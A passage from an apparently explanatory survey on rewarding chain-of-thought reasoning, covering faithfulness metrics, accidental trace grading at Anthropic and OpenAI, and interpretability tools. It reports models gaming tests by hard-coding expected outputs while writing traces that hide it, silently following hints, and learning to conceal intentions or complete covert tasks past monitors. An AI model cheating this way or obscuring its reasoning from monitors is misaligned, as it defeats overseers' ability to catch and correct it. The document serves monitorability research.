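CRoS has the highest accuracy, although the test contained only 500 problems. In another evaluation with many attempts per problem, its lead over the answer reward in single-attempt accuracy was smaller (45.8% to 44.2%). Yu, Chen and colleagues also report that CRoS produced the most responses with both a right answer and a valid trace. The table shows that this came from more right answers, while the proportion of right answers with valid reasoning hardly changed. Rewarding dependence therefore did not make the reasoning more valid.

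The results on hints are also mixed. Models trained with CRoS admitted to using a hint much more often, but they also followed hints more often. If the two rates apply to the same questions, the share of all questions on which the model silently followed a hint rose from about 11% with the answer reward to 14% with CRoS. A supervisor would then catch a larger fraction of the cases where the model followed a hint, but miss more in total. CRoS models were also less likely to decline questions that have no answer. Yu, Chen and colleagues suspect that these problems come with any real increase in how much the answer depends on the trace, because whatever a model writes in its trace then carries over into its answer.

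CRoS scores a trace with a frozen model, whereas CIR, despite its faults, tests the model that wrote the trace. The frozen model reads the question, the trace and the answer, but it has no access to how the trained model reached that answer. It would therefore give traces A and C the same score if they were long enough to scramble. CRoS rewards text whose order matters to a reader, and any effect on how much the trained model relies on its trace is indirect.

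### Changing the update instead of the reward

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* doesn't score the reasoning, so the model has no reasoning score to game. It keeps the ordinary answer reward but changes how the model learns from it. The change is meant to weaken what the model learns about going straight from question to answer, so that more of the relevant information has to pass through the trace.

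The paper tests four ways of doing this:

- *Update mask* hides the question from the answer tokens while GRPO calculates its update.
- *Gradient mask* leaves the question visible but prevents the update from strengthening the direct connection between question and answer.
- *CoT Gradient* lets only the trace's tokens contribute to changes in the model's parameters.
- *FACT* disturbs the model's internal representation of the question during the update, which makes the question less reliable as a shortcut.

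In all four, the model still sees the whole question when it generates its responses.

The first experiment used the arithmetic questions with mostly correct hints. All four methods made traces much more likely to contain the hinted number than ordinary GRPO did. This alone is weak evidence, because a trace that ends with the model's answer will contain the hinted number whenever the model follows the hint. A more convincing test changed the hint in either the question or the trace and measured which change affected the answer more. With ordinary GRPO, the hint in the question came to matter more as training went on. With three of the four methods, the hint in the trace mattered about as much or more, while the fourth, FACT, improved less consistently. CoT Gradient also raised accuracy on questions with wrong hints.

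In the second experiment, models had to repair faulty programs and earned a reward for passing a set of visible tests. With every training method, the models cheated by writing a table of the expected outputs. They passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones. Models trained with ordinary GRPO described a normal search for bugs in their reasoning traces and almost never mentioned the table. Models trained with CoT Gradient, update mask or FACT mentioned it much more often, but gradient mask did not help. A separate language-model judge confirmed the overall pattern, and a larger model behaved similarly.

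These traces became more faithful but the solutions did not improve, a change from something like trace C towards trace B. A supervisor who sees the cheating can penalise it or change the tests.

The last experiment tested whether the effect carries over to a situation the model had not seen in training. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths problems without hints, then added wrong hints to the test questions. Models trained with CoT Gradient were as accurate without hints as those trained with ordinary GRPO, and followed the wrong hints about as often. But the GRPO models explicitly acknowledged the hints less often as training went on, while the rate stayed stable with CoT Gradient. Since CoT Gradient contains nothing specific to hints, this result is better evidence of a general change than success on the training task would be.

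### Does improving one measure improve the others?

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, tested whether training a model to do better on one measure of faithfulness improves its results on the others, as it should if they all measure the same property. Their method, FaithMATE, samples several traces for each question, scores them on one measure, and trains the model to prefer the highest-scoring trace, in some runs by contrasting it with the lowest-scoring one. They used three models and two sets of multiple-choice questions, and tested each trained model on all six measures.

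Four of the measures alter the trace and record how the probability of the answer changes. Early Answering cuts the trace short, Adding Mistake inserts an error, Filler Token replaces the text with meaningless symbols, and Paraphrasing rewords part of it. A faithful model should change its answer in the first three cases but not in the last. A fifth measure compares the words in the question that influenced the trace with those that influenced the answer. The sixth adjusts the model's parameters to make it unlearn the knowledge behind a step, then checks whether its answer changes.

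Training on one of the four trace-altering measures improved another of them in 96 of 144 comparisons. That is more than the 72 expected if improvements and declines were equally likely, but far fewer than expected if the measures were interchangeable. Training on the unlearning measure more reliably improved the other measures, doing so in 47 of 55 comparisons. Accuracy rose by 6 to 8 percentage points on one set of questions and stayed about the same on the other.

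Adding Mistake and Paraphrasing conflicted most. Training on Adding Mistake made the Paraphrasing result worse in 8 of 12 cases. Sun and colleagues attribute this to Adding Mistake rewarding sensitivity to changes in the trace, while Paraphrasing rewards stability when only the wording changes. A model can become more sensitive by following its reasoning closely or by becoming easier to disturb in general, and of the four tests only Paraphrasing penalises the second.

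In a further experiment, Sun and colleagues combined the parameters of two Llama models, one trained on Early Answering and the other on Filler Token. The combined model scored 0.38 on both measures, up from the original model's 0.12 on Early Answering and 0.15 on Filler Token. But its Paraphrasing result moved further from the ideal value of zero, from a distance of 0.02 to 0.04. Someone using only the first two measures would have missed this shift. It is small compared with the gains, so general instability probably accounts for only part of them.

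Sun and colleagues note that no measure can establish which of these changes are real gains in faithfulness, because nobody has an independent record of how the model reached its answers. Their questions were all multiple choice. They doubt that the unlearning test would work for mathematics or code, because numbers and operators appear in so many calculations that making a model forget one step could damage unrelated ones.

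## What AI companies report about grading reasoning traces

Most of the experiments that reward reasoning directly use small models, and companies publish much less about how they train their largest ones. DeepSeek is an exception. It trained R1-Zero on answers and format alone, and left the reasoning steps unscored because of reward hacking. This objection applies to unreliable scorers, so a good enough step checker would overcome it.

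OpenAI and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, want to read reasoning traces for signs that a model is misbehaving, and they think grading the traces could make them less revealing. This concern is about faithfulness (whether a trace reflects the model's actual reasoning) rather than validity (whether the steps are correct), so it would apply even to a perfect step checker.

### The argument for leaving traces ungraded

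OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines *monitorability* as how well a monitor, usually another language model, can predict aspects of a model's behaviour, such as whether it is cheating. OpenAI gives two reasons to expect traces to be monitorable if training rewards only the result. First, training doesn't encourage the model to disguise its reasoning, because it never penalises what the model writes in the trace. Second, training favours traces that help the model reach a high-reward answer, so they should contain reasoning that the model uses.

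A reward on the trace depends on what is written in the trace. Suppose a grader lowers the reward whenever a trace mentions cancelling the 6s in 16/64. The model can avoid the penalty by dividing instead, or it can keep cancelling internally and write out a division. Both earn the same reward, but in the second case the trace no longer shows what the model is doing.

In March 2025, OpenAI recommended against "applying strong optimization pressure directly to the CoTs of frontier reasoning models", in a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Most Forbidden Technique*. OpenAI's experiments had suggested that training a trace to meet specific criteria may improve performance at first, but leaves some misbehaviour in place and can teach the model to hide its intentions. Hidden intentions would make it less effective to monitor traces, a method that had been very successful at catching models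 that tried to subvert the tests in programming tasks. OpenAI presented the recommendation as provisional and hoped that researchers would find a safe way to optimise traces.

The claim that training favours useful traces is the weaker part of the argument. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues found tasks on which models trained on answers alone wrote traces they didn't need. OpenAI also lists ways training could make traces less revealing even when the traces aren't graded. Limits on length encourage a model to write less, and a model may learn to avoid reasoning that tends to end in low rewards. In two of OpenAI's large training runs, monitorability rose early and then changed little, much as Xiong and colleagues found in small models. OpenAI cautions that much longer training could still reduce it.

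### Accidental exposure at Anthropic

In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) updated the Claude Opus 4.5 system card, which describes the model's tests, to clarify that the company still did not train on traces. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a risk update for its Claude Mythos Preview model that a technical error had given reward code access to the traces in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes (individual attempts at a task). These episodes involved using a computer's graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering tasks. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

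A trace doesn't necessarily affect the reward, even when the reward code has access to it. A program that only compares the final answer with a reference gives the same score whatever the trace contains. But in some cases the reward code included preference models, which are trained to predict which responses people would prefer, and a trace could affect their scores. The 8% therefore measures how often a trace could have influenced the reward, which may be more often than it did.

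*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, describes earlier incidents. A separate error exposed the traces in fewer than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's samples to grading, mostly near the end of training. The traces of an older model, Opus 4, were also exposed, apparently because Anthropic had not made clear whether it wanted to avoid this.

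Redwood thinks that inspecting 100 random inputs to the reward code would probably have revealed the larger error. If 8% of inputs contain a trace, a random sample of 100 would miss all of them about once in 4,000 tries. If 0.01% do, the sample would miss them 99% of the time. For rarer errors, an automated test could change only the trace and check whether the reward changes. Redwood guesses that a process to catch most faulty training tasks would have taken a couple of person-weeks to build.

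Anthropic gave new estimates in its August 2026 risk report, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes:

| Model | Episodes with exposed traces |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | 2.7% |

The estimate for Mythos Preview is lower than the April estimate, possibly because the new figures count only episodes that Anthropic used for training. Anthropic wrote that it had believed it had removed almost all sources of exposure, but then found more. According to a news report carried by Webull, the 2.7% figure is a lower bound, and Anthropic is aiming for less than 0.1% with its new controls.

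The effect on the models is harder to establish. In April, Anthropic said it didn't know whether the error had significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning, but thought it might have made the model better at reasoning opaquely or keeping secrets. By August, according to Mowshowitz's summary, Anthropic believed the exposure had substantially damaged the model's monitorability, based on results from SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model tries to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. Anthropic saw no sign that the traces had become less faithful. Both findings can be true because a model can get better at leaving a secret out of its trace while still relying on the reasoning it writes there. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary from September 2026, concludes that the exposure did not seem to do much damage at current capability levels.

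Anthropic has little confidence that any leading model gives a complete account of its reasoning, but it argues that a model that needs many successive steps to work something out probably has to write them down. Mythos Preview can solve much longer maths problems with a trace than without one. When Anthropic replaced the model's reasoning on maths problems with a paraphrase, its performance did not suffer, so it was not relying on a code hidden in the wording. This is good evidence for mathematics, but most of the kinds of task with exposed traces were not mathematical.

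A reader of Redwood's post wondered whether Mythos Preview's control over its traces differed between the kinds of task with exposed traces and other kinds, such as software engineering. That comparison could partly make up for the lack of a control run with the same training but no exposure. It could miss an effect that had spread to every kind of task, since the same parameters produce all the traces.

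Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports that Mythos 5.1 was among the best models the company had tested at controlling what it writes in its trace and at completing covert tasks undetected. Anthropic took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Mythos 5.1 is also generally more capable than its predecessors, so the result doesn't show whether exposed traces contributed to it.

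### OpenAI's evidence on whether exposure did harm

In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had made a mistake similar to Anthropic's, although Redwood's post about Anthropic had praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its traces out of grading. OpenAI built a system to detect trace grading, ran it on past training, and found that some graders had received the traces of models it later released. These graders were language models whose scores helped determine the reward. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, a reasoning model, the affected grader scored 1.5% of responses.

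OpenAI concluded that the exposure was unlikely to have substantially affected monitorability. It shared a draft of its analysis with Redwood Research, which published an assessment, *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*.

OpenAI checked whether seeing the trace changed the grader's scores. A grader that saw traces agreed with one that didn't about as often as two graders that didn't see them agreed when given slightly different prompts. The models' monitorability scores also stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI reran the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and again found no effect on the monitorability score. This is the closest thing to a control run in the disclosures, but OpenAI did not do the same for GPT-5.4 Thinking. It also ran experiments that deliberately put pressure on traces, and found that various amounts of training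 did not change the properties it measured. All but one of these experiments applied pressure to more samples than the accident had affected in any released model.

Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI. It estimated that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about deploying the models. Much of the remaining doubt is about effects too small for the tests to detect. If two graders that can't see the trace disagree on 3% of responses because their prompts differ, the comparison can't rule out that seeing the trace changed the score for another 1%. Redwood guesses that the whole training run might have used ten trillion tokens, in which case 1% of the affected 1.5% would be 1.5 billion tokens. That is possibly more training than in almost any published experiment on how quickly grading makes traces less revealing.

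The effect could also be narrow. Suppose the model mentions a desire for power in 0.1% of the responses that the affected grader sees, and the grader penalises only those. Those would be only 15 of every million responses in training, but the model might learn to stop mentioning the desire without losing it. The monitorability score could stay the same because the rest of the trace would be as revealing as before. Redwood put the chance that the exposure suppressed mentions of power-seeking goals or similar warning signs at about 3%. OpenAI staff told Redwood they thought this was unlikely but could not share why. Even if it happened, Redwood expects that traces would still reveal most attempts to do something harmful, though early evidence that the model had bad goals would be missing.

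Redwood found OpenAI's case reasonable for readers who trust the company, but not convincing for those who suspect it of selecting favourable evidence. The amount of reinforcement learning determines how much a weak effect could matter, but that amount is commercially sensitive. Anthropic also redacted parts of its April update to protect intellectual property. Each company chose its own tests and which results to publish. Outside review helped somewhat, since OpenAI added answers to Redwood's most important questions before publishing.

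Accidental grading may not be the main influence on how revealing traces are. Companies train new models partly on the outputs of older ones, which could pass on any tendency to omit reasoning. Anthropic also disclosed that it had filtered some of this data with tools that could read the traces. Changes to a model's design could also affect how much its traces reveal. According to *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, The Information reported that OpenAI was using *recurrent depth*, which lets a model do more internal computation before writing each token. The report added that OpenAI's Astra model had not shown a problem in practice.

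### Where the policy conflicts with rewarding valid steps

In 2023, OpenAI itself argued for scoring reasoning steps. The models in that work wrote a single solution that served as both reasoning and output. Current reasoning models write a private trace and then a separate response, so a grader can read the response without seeing the trace. The grader in DeepSeekMath-V2 and formal proof checkers both score the proof a model submits, which is compatible with leaving traces ungraded. Someone who needs a valid derivation can ask for one in the response, and a supervisor can still read the ungraded trace.

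The conflict arises when the step scores apply to the private trace. A step checker would give trace B a low score, so the model could learn either to divide or to hide the cancellation behind a valid derivation. The model would also have an incentive to leave out false starts, which show how it found the answer.

It is unclear how often a reward for valid steps would have this effect. OpenAI based its warning on attempts to stop models from thinking about cheating, but a penalty for bad arithmetic gives a model less reason to hide its intentions. Hiding its reasoning would also make a model worse at hard problems, where it needs the written steps to reach the answer. The conflict should therefore be greatest on tasks that the model can do without writing out its reasoning.

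*Output supervision can obfuscate the CoT* reports that penalising a property of a model's output can also suppress that property in its reasoning trace, even when the trace isn't graded. One explanation is that, in GRPO, a penalty lowers the advantage of every token the model generates, including those in the trace. If models that openly plan to cheat are more likely to be caught by the grader, training will discourage the open planning as well as the cheating. One remedy is to have separate models write the reasoning and the output. The remedies tested made traces easier to monitor in two of three settings, with no loss in performance.

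Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood suspects that this kind of spillover matters more for Claude than the accidental exposure does. He thinks Claude's traces reveal less of its reasoning than those of OpenAI's models, largely because Claude doesn't distinguish strongly between its trace and its output. Rewards for valid proofs might cause less spillover than penalties for bad behaviour, because a model can write failed attempts in its trace and still submit a proof that earns full marks.

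## What it would take to interpret a reward for reasoning

OpenAI could identify which graders had received reasoning traces, but it needed several more experiments to estimate whether the traces had changed the scores, and some doubt remained. We can tell which behavior a reward reinforces only if we know what the scorer receives, which changes to a trace alter the score, and which internal features of the scorer produce that score. We also need to know whether the model being trained used the step that earned the score, and whether all of this still holds after training.

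### Testing the requirements on 16/64

A reward can favour one trace over another only if its inputs differ between them. An outcome reward can separate only trace D from the others. A PRM can also separate trace A from trace B, but not from trace C. A scorer that also received the model's activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text, could in principle score all four differently.

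Perturbation tests can reveal whether a scorer ignores part of its input. But if the score falls when the illegal cancellation replaces the division, the reason is still unclear. The scorer may have learned that deleting digits isn't division, or only that phrases like "cross out" are rare in good solutions. These explanations imply different scores for a cancellation written in textbook language, so predicting the score of new text requires some knowledge of the features inside the scorer.

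Studying the scorer can't show whether the model used a step, because that depends on the model that wrote it. The CIR measure of Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues tests this from outside the model by cutting the trace short.

Any of these findings can stop holding as the language model is trained. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that a reward model's accuracy on held-out data doesn't guarantee good behaviour once training has changed what the language model writes. For example, a PRM that rejects "cross out the 6s" might accept the same step worded as "remove the common factor of 6", and training would then favour that wording.

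### Different rewards that fit the same data

Even unlimited data may not determine a reward. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly which rewards remain possible given several kinds of data. For example, the total reward of every possible complete attempt determines the step rewards only up to potential-based shaping, with a potential of zero at the start, and arbitrary changes to the reward for steps that no attempt can reach.

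Shaping can change the apparent value of a step completely. In this example there is no discounting, and the second reward adds a potential of 0.6 at 2/8:

| Step | Reward 1 | Reward 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 16/64 → 2/8 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 2/8 → 1/4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 2/8 → 1/3 | 0 | −0.6 |

Under both rewards, the correct solution totals 1 and the wrong one totals 0. Reward 1 gives the first step no value, while reward 2 makes it worth more than the step that finishes the problem. Scoring more solutions could not show which reward produced the totals. Even more rewards would fit if we observed only the best possible behaviour, because any reward that makes the same actions best would be consistent with it.

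The freedom to change rewards for unreached steps matters when the questions change. For example, one reward might be for the correct value of a fraction and another for the value obtained by cancelling the shared digit. The two give every response the same score on 16/64 and the few other fractions where cancelling works, but on 13/39 the first rewards 1/3 and the second rewards 1/9. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) describes this as a problem for safety audits, since two rewards can produce identical outputs in training and encourage very different behaviour afterwards.

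Comparisons of partial attempts are much more informative. Skalse and colleagues prove that these comparisons determine the reward of every possible step, provided they include single steps and empty attempts. The proof assumes unlimited data and a labeller whose mistakes become rarer, in a known pattern, as the difference in reward grows. The error rate then shows how much better one fragment is than another. This is a formal argument for collecting judgments of steps as well as of answers. The judgments would still reflect only the labeller's standard, which could be a step's chance of leading to a correct answer rather than its validity.

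The ambiguity is harmless for some purposes. Rewards 1 and 2 have the same best strategy, so a developer who only wants that strategy can use either. But someone who wants to know whether the first step is rewarded would reach opposite conclusions from the two.

Developers who have a PRM can also run it on any text and read the step scores to tell rewards 1 and 2 apart. The ambiguity remains in what the PRM's training labels taught it about unfamiliar text, and in any attempt to infer a trained language model's objective from its behaviour alone. For the second problem, *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) infers a probability distribution over possible rewards instead of a single best guess. More evidence narrows the distribution, and the method flags prompts on which the inferred reward can't be trusted. Applied to the fractions, it should treat both candidate rewards as plausible until the evidence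 includes a case like 13/39.

Extra assumptions can also reduce the ambiguity. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) proves that a method can recover the factors behind a reward if the data come from several environments that differ only in irrelevant factors. The method recovers them "up to an invertible transformation", meaning it captures the right information but possibly in scrambled form. A person would still have to work out what the recovered factors mean.

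### Features inside a reward model

A *sparse autoencoder* is a network trained to describe another network's activations using a few active features from a very large set. Ideally, each feature responds to one recognisable thing. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built one into a reward model that predicts which responses people prefer. They trained the autoencoder on activations from halfway through Llama-3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. They then discarded the later layers and calculated the reward as

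reward = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … ,

where each z is the activity of a feature and each w is a learned weight. GPT-4o wrote a description of each feature from the texts that activated it.

One feature, described as calculations and programming, has a weight of +0.0008, and one for derogatory language has a weight of about -0.0008. The researchers changed the weight of a single safety-related feature to check that the features control the score. Scores for the preferred responses to safety questions rose, while scores for other responses barely moved. This design didn't reduce accuracy. The version built from the 8-billion-parameter model scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a test of agreement with preferred responses, and the best of the other models scored 72.5.

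The weighted sum shows how the features combine, but the layers that compute the features remain unexplained. The feature descriptions are also too coarse to distinguish the four 16/64 traces. A boxed final answer and a remark about reusable code both activated the calculation feature. All four traces contain calculations and would probably activate it too, so from its positive weight we could conclude that mathematical-looking text raises the score, but not whether the mathematics has to be valid.

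*SAFER* (2025) also applies a sparse autoencoder to a reward model. It identifies safety-related features and tests them by using them to corrupt or clean the preference data. Both studies examined general preference models rather than PRMs, so neither shows which features a PRM uses to reject a step.

A feature that separates good reasoning from bad may be tracking something much simpler than reasoning quality. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features on Llama-3.1-8B's activations as it processed 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward traces from GRPO training. A selected subset of the features separated the two groups with a score of 0.79, where 1 means perfectly distinct clusters. With all the features, the score was 0.005.

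They then tried to separate the groups without looking inside the model. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random high-reward trace above a random low-reward one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. A simple classifier based on words and phrases reached 0.75 on traces it hadn't seen. A classifier using only three cues (length, whether the reasoning section was closed, and whether there was a boxed answer) reached about 0.70, though this figure varied a lot between test splits. About 99% of high-reward traces had a boxed answer, compared with 69% of low-reward ones. Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the features mostly detect whether a solution is complete. Traces A to D are all complete, so such features would not separate them.

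This autoencoder described a language model's activations, not a reward model's, but the warning applies to reward models too. Anyone who looks for features that differ between high-scoring and low-scoring responses will also pick up other differences between those responses.

### Why internal evidence might separate traces A and C

Pan and colleagues use the term "faithfulness bias" for the tendency of reward models to score plausible explanations higher than faithful ones. Better training on text can't fully remove this bias, because traces A and C have the same text.

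A model's parameters and the text it has processed determine its activations, so a model that writes the same words in response to the same prompt performs the same computation each time. Traces A and C can therefore match word for word but involve different computations only if they come from models with different parameters or from different prompts, for example if only one prompt contained a hint. As its parameters change during training, a model could stop using its derivation but still write the same trace. A PRM would give the trace the same score before and after, but measuring the activations might reveal the change.

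### Checking a step from the computation behind it

In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) tried to detect wrong reasoning steps from how a model computed them. They replaced some components of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with *transcoders*, which approximate those components using a small number of active features. For each reasoning step, they drew an *attribution graph*. Its nodes are input tokens, active features and possible outputs, and its edges estimate how strongly one node influenced another. They then trained a classifier to predict whether each step was correct, using statistics of its graph such as the number of active features and the density of connections.

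The comparison methods used the model's output probabilities or its raw activations. The last column shows how many correct steps the graph classifier would wrongly flag if it were set to catch 95% of the errors.

| Task | AUC, graph classifier | AUC, best other method | Correct steps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.92 | 0.76 | 37% |
| Boolean logic | 0.76 | 0.59 | 79% |
| GSM8K | 0.70 | 0.63 | 80% |

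The graphs clearly contain information about errors, but a reward that penalised four out of five correct steps on school maths problems wouldn't be much use. Zhao and colleagues present the method as a scientific tool and say it takes too much computation for routine checking. They didn't compare it with a PRM, so the results don't show that examining the model's internal computation works better than reading the step.

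The signs of error also differed between tasks. A classifier trained on arithmetic had an AUC of only 0.57 on GSM8K, and one trained on GSM8K did worse than guessing on Boolean logic. Training on all three tasks together restored most of the performance, so the method seems to need labelled errors from each kind of task.

The most interesting result is that the researchers could correct errors by changing individual features inside the model. When asked to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model correctly found that 5 + 9 = 14, then multiplied by 7 too early and wrote 98. The classifier flagged this step, and the researchers traced the error to a feature associated with multiplication. When they set that feature to zero and let the model continue from the same point, it wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and reached the right answer, 147. They fixed another error by strengthening a feature that was too weak.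 These corrections are causal evidence about the model's computation, which a correlation between graph statistics and errors can't provide, but they come from only two selected cases.

These labels concern validity. In the arithmetic task, a program marked a step correct if its calculation was right, and such a program would accept trace B. The graphs, as used here, would not identify trace C either, because each graph describes how the model produced a step, whereas faithfulness depends on what the model did with the step later. One could instead draw the graph for the final answer and compare the influence that passed through the trace with the influence directly from the question. Zhao and colleagues note that Ameisen and colleagues had already used attribution graphs to examine faithfulness, but by inspecting them rather than using an automated test.

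Any such comparison would be approximate. The graph describes the modified model, whose transcoders only imitate the original components. Zhao and colleagues also pruned each graph to the parts that carried most of the influence, for example 80%, which could remove a weak direct path from question to answer.

### Has the model already settled on its answer?

A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict something from a model's activations. If a probe can predict the final answer before the model has written any reasoning, the answer may already be determined. Mendi and Bent cite work by Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, who found final answers encoded at this stage.

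Mendi and Bent trained probes on Qwen3-8B as it decided whether to join a conversation. When the model reasoned before deciding, a probe applied before the reasoning predicted the decision with an AUC of 0.66. A classifier given only the conversation's text reached 0.63, so there was little sign of an early decision. After the reasoning, the probe's AUC was 0.98. In a version of the model fine-tuned to decide without reasoning, the probe predicted the decision almost perfectly from the prompt onwards, with an AUC of 0.997, compared with 0.62 from the text alone.

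The text-only comparison is essential because the question "simplify 16/64" determines the right answer, so a sufficiently powerful probe could compute 1/4 even if the model had not. High probe accuracy after the reasoning is also weak evidence, because the activations then contain information about the text the model has just written, and the probe may only be detecting the stated conclusion. Mendi and Bent add that accuracy is misleading when one decision is much more common than the other. In their data, speaking was the right decision only about 13% of the time, so always predicting silence would be about 87% accurate.

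*When Confidence Rises Too Early* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) looks for early commitment without training a probe. Its method, ConfLens, makes the model begin its answer after each reasoning step and measures how concentrated the next-token probabilities are. If nearly all the probability is on one token, the model has in effect committed to an answer. ConfLens combines these measurements into one score for the trace, which is high when the model commits early.

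The experiments used models with 3 to 4 billion parameters in situations designed to encourage shortcuts. In one, the prompt said that a Stanford professor thought the answer was a particular number. In another, training taught the model that the question's index number was the answer. In a third, the reward accepted any answer divisible by 5. A trace counted as a shortcut if its answer passed only while the hint or the flaw in the reward was present.

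ConfLens separated shortcuts from other traces with an AUC of 0.78 to 0.95 on maths problems, depending on the model and the situation, and 0.64 to 0.77 on code, where answers are longer. On the maths traces, its F1 score, which balances missed shortcuts against false alarms, was 0.73 to 0.95, compared with 0.59 to 0.66 for GPT-4o reading them as a monitor. The models' own estimates of how likely their answers were to pass were unreliable, and were often lower when the models took a shortcut.

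Zhang, Liu and colleagues then gave two 8-billion-parameter reward models a mixture of right and wrong answers, with and without shortcuts. Among the maths responses that the reward models accepted, the share with right answers was 9.4 percentage points higher than the share without shortcuts. When ConfLens flagged a trace, the researchers added a sentence warning that the response was probably inconsistent with the model's internal decision-making. With these warnings, the reward models accepted fewer shortcuts and stayed about as accurate. The test shows that internal evidence can change a score when the original text gives no reason to, although the warnings did not teach the reward models to detect shortcuts themselves.

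On 16/64, this method should flag trace C, where the model would be committed to 1/4 from the start, but not trace B, where the model becomes confident only after cancelling the 6s. An early answer doesn't prove that the trace is useless. A model might begin with a confident guess and still change it if the derivation came out differently, or it might be confident because the question is easy. Testing whether the model relies on the trace requires an intervention, such as changing the written step or the internal representation of the early answer and seeing which change affects the final answer.

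### Rewards computed from internal states

Han, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *From Rewarding What Models Say to How They Think*, trained a reward model whose input is activations and *attention maps*, which record how much each token draws on earlier ones. Their Attention Process Reward Model (APRM) has about 46 million parameters and scores traces written by Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters. It groups tokens into a small number of learned concepts, builds a graph of the attention between them, and gives the whole trace a single score.

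They motivate this with *textual reward aliasing*, their term for different internal processes producing the same text and so receiving the same reward. Their proof concerns attention. Suppose three tokens carry the values 1, 2 and 3. Attention weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 give an average of 2, and so do weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. A long text has many such combinations. But if two attention patterns give the same result, everything the model computes from that result is also the same. The proof therefore covers internal differences that have no effect, unlike the difference between traces A and C. Rewarding attention maps has a related weakness, because a model could earn a higher score by changing its attention in ways that don't affect its reasoning.

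APRM learns to score a trace with a right answer above a trace with a wrong answer to the same question, and a real attention map above a randomly disturbed one. It ranked 78.6% of trace pairs correctly for the smaller model and 85.3% for the larger. When Han and colleagues shuffled the attention information, these figures fell to 62.5% and 75.7%, so the score depends on attention.

During reinforcement learning, the advantage of each response becomes

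ordinary advantage + β × (APRM score − group's average APRM score),

where β sets the weight of the internal score. The table shows the effect on GRPO, averaged over four sets of maths problems.

| Model | Right answers per attempt | At least one right in eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 33.4% → 34.8% | 52.6% → 56.0% |
| 4 billion parameters | 45.5% → 45.7% | 61.7% → 65.1% |

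About half of each gain in the last column comes from solving two more of the 30 problems on the 2025 AIME, which counts for a quarter of the average.

Han and colleagues also report that APRM's scores contain information about reasoning quality beyond answer correctness and response length. Among traces with right answers, the scores correlated at 0.36 to 0.40 with quality ratings from another language model. This is some evidence of validity, but the rater saw only the text. Its ratings therefore can't show whether APRM detects anything a good reader would miss, or whether the model that wrote the trace used it to reach the answer.

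APRM receives the kind of evidence that might separate trace C from trace A, but it isn't trained to use that evidence to tell them apart, because both traces have right answers and would never form a training pair. If models that decide early are also more often right, APRM could even learn to prefer trace C. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes studies in which probes found information in particular layers about whether answers were correct. A reward model trained on answer labels could rely on such information, and its score would then be another estimate of whether the answer is right.

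### When a probe becomes the reward

Mendi and Bent rewarded only changes in behaviour and kept their probes out of training so they could still use the probes to audit the result. A probe detects a pattern that accompanied some property in a particular model. Training on the probe's output rewards anything that produces the pattern, even if the property is absent, and also changes the activations the probe depends on.

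If a developer penalises early commitment to discourage trace C, the model could stop deciding early. It could also keep deciding early but store the answer in a form the probe doesn't recognise, or learn to spread out its probabilities whenever it is made to answer early. Trace C would then produce the same measurements as trace A. Yu, Chen and colleagues suspected something similar when their model, trained with the CIR reward, seemed to withhold useful information from its trace.

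Han and colleagues periodically retrain APRM on new responses to keep up with changing activations. This is practical because a program can label each response by checking its answer. Retraining a probe for faithfulness would require new examples of traces that the model did and did not use. Researchers can create these by planting hints and then removing them, as Zhang, Liu and colleagues did, but the 16/64 example contains no hint to remove. A probe trained on planted hints would also have to work on ordinary problems, and Zhao and colleagues' error classifiers did not transfer well even from arithmetic to school maths.
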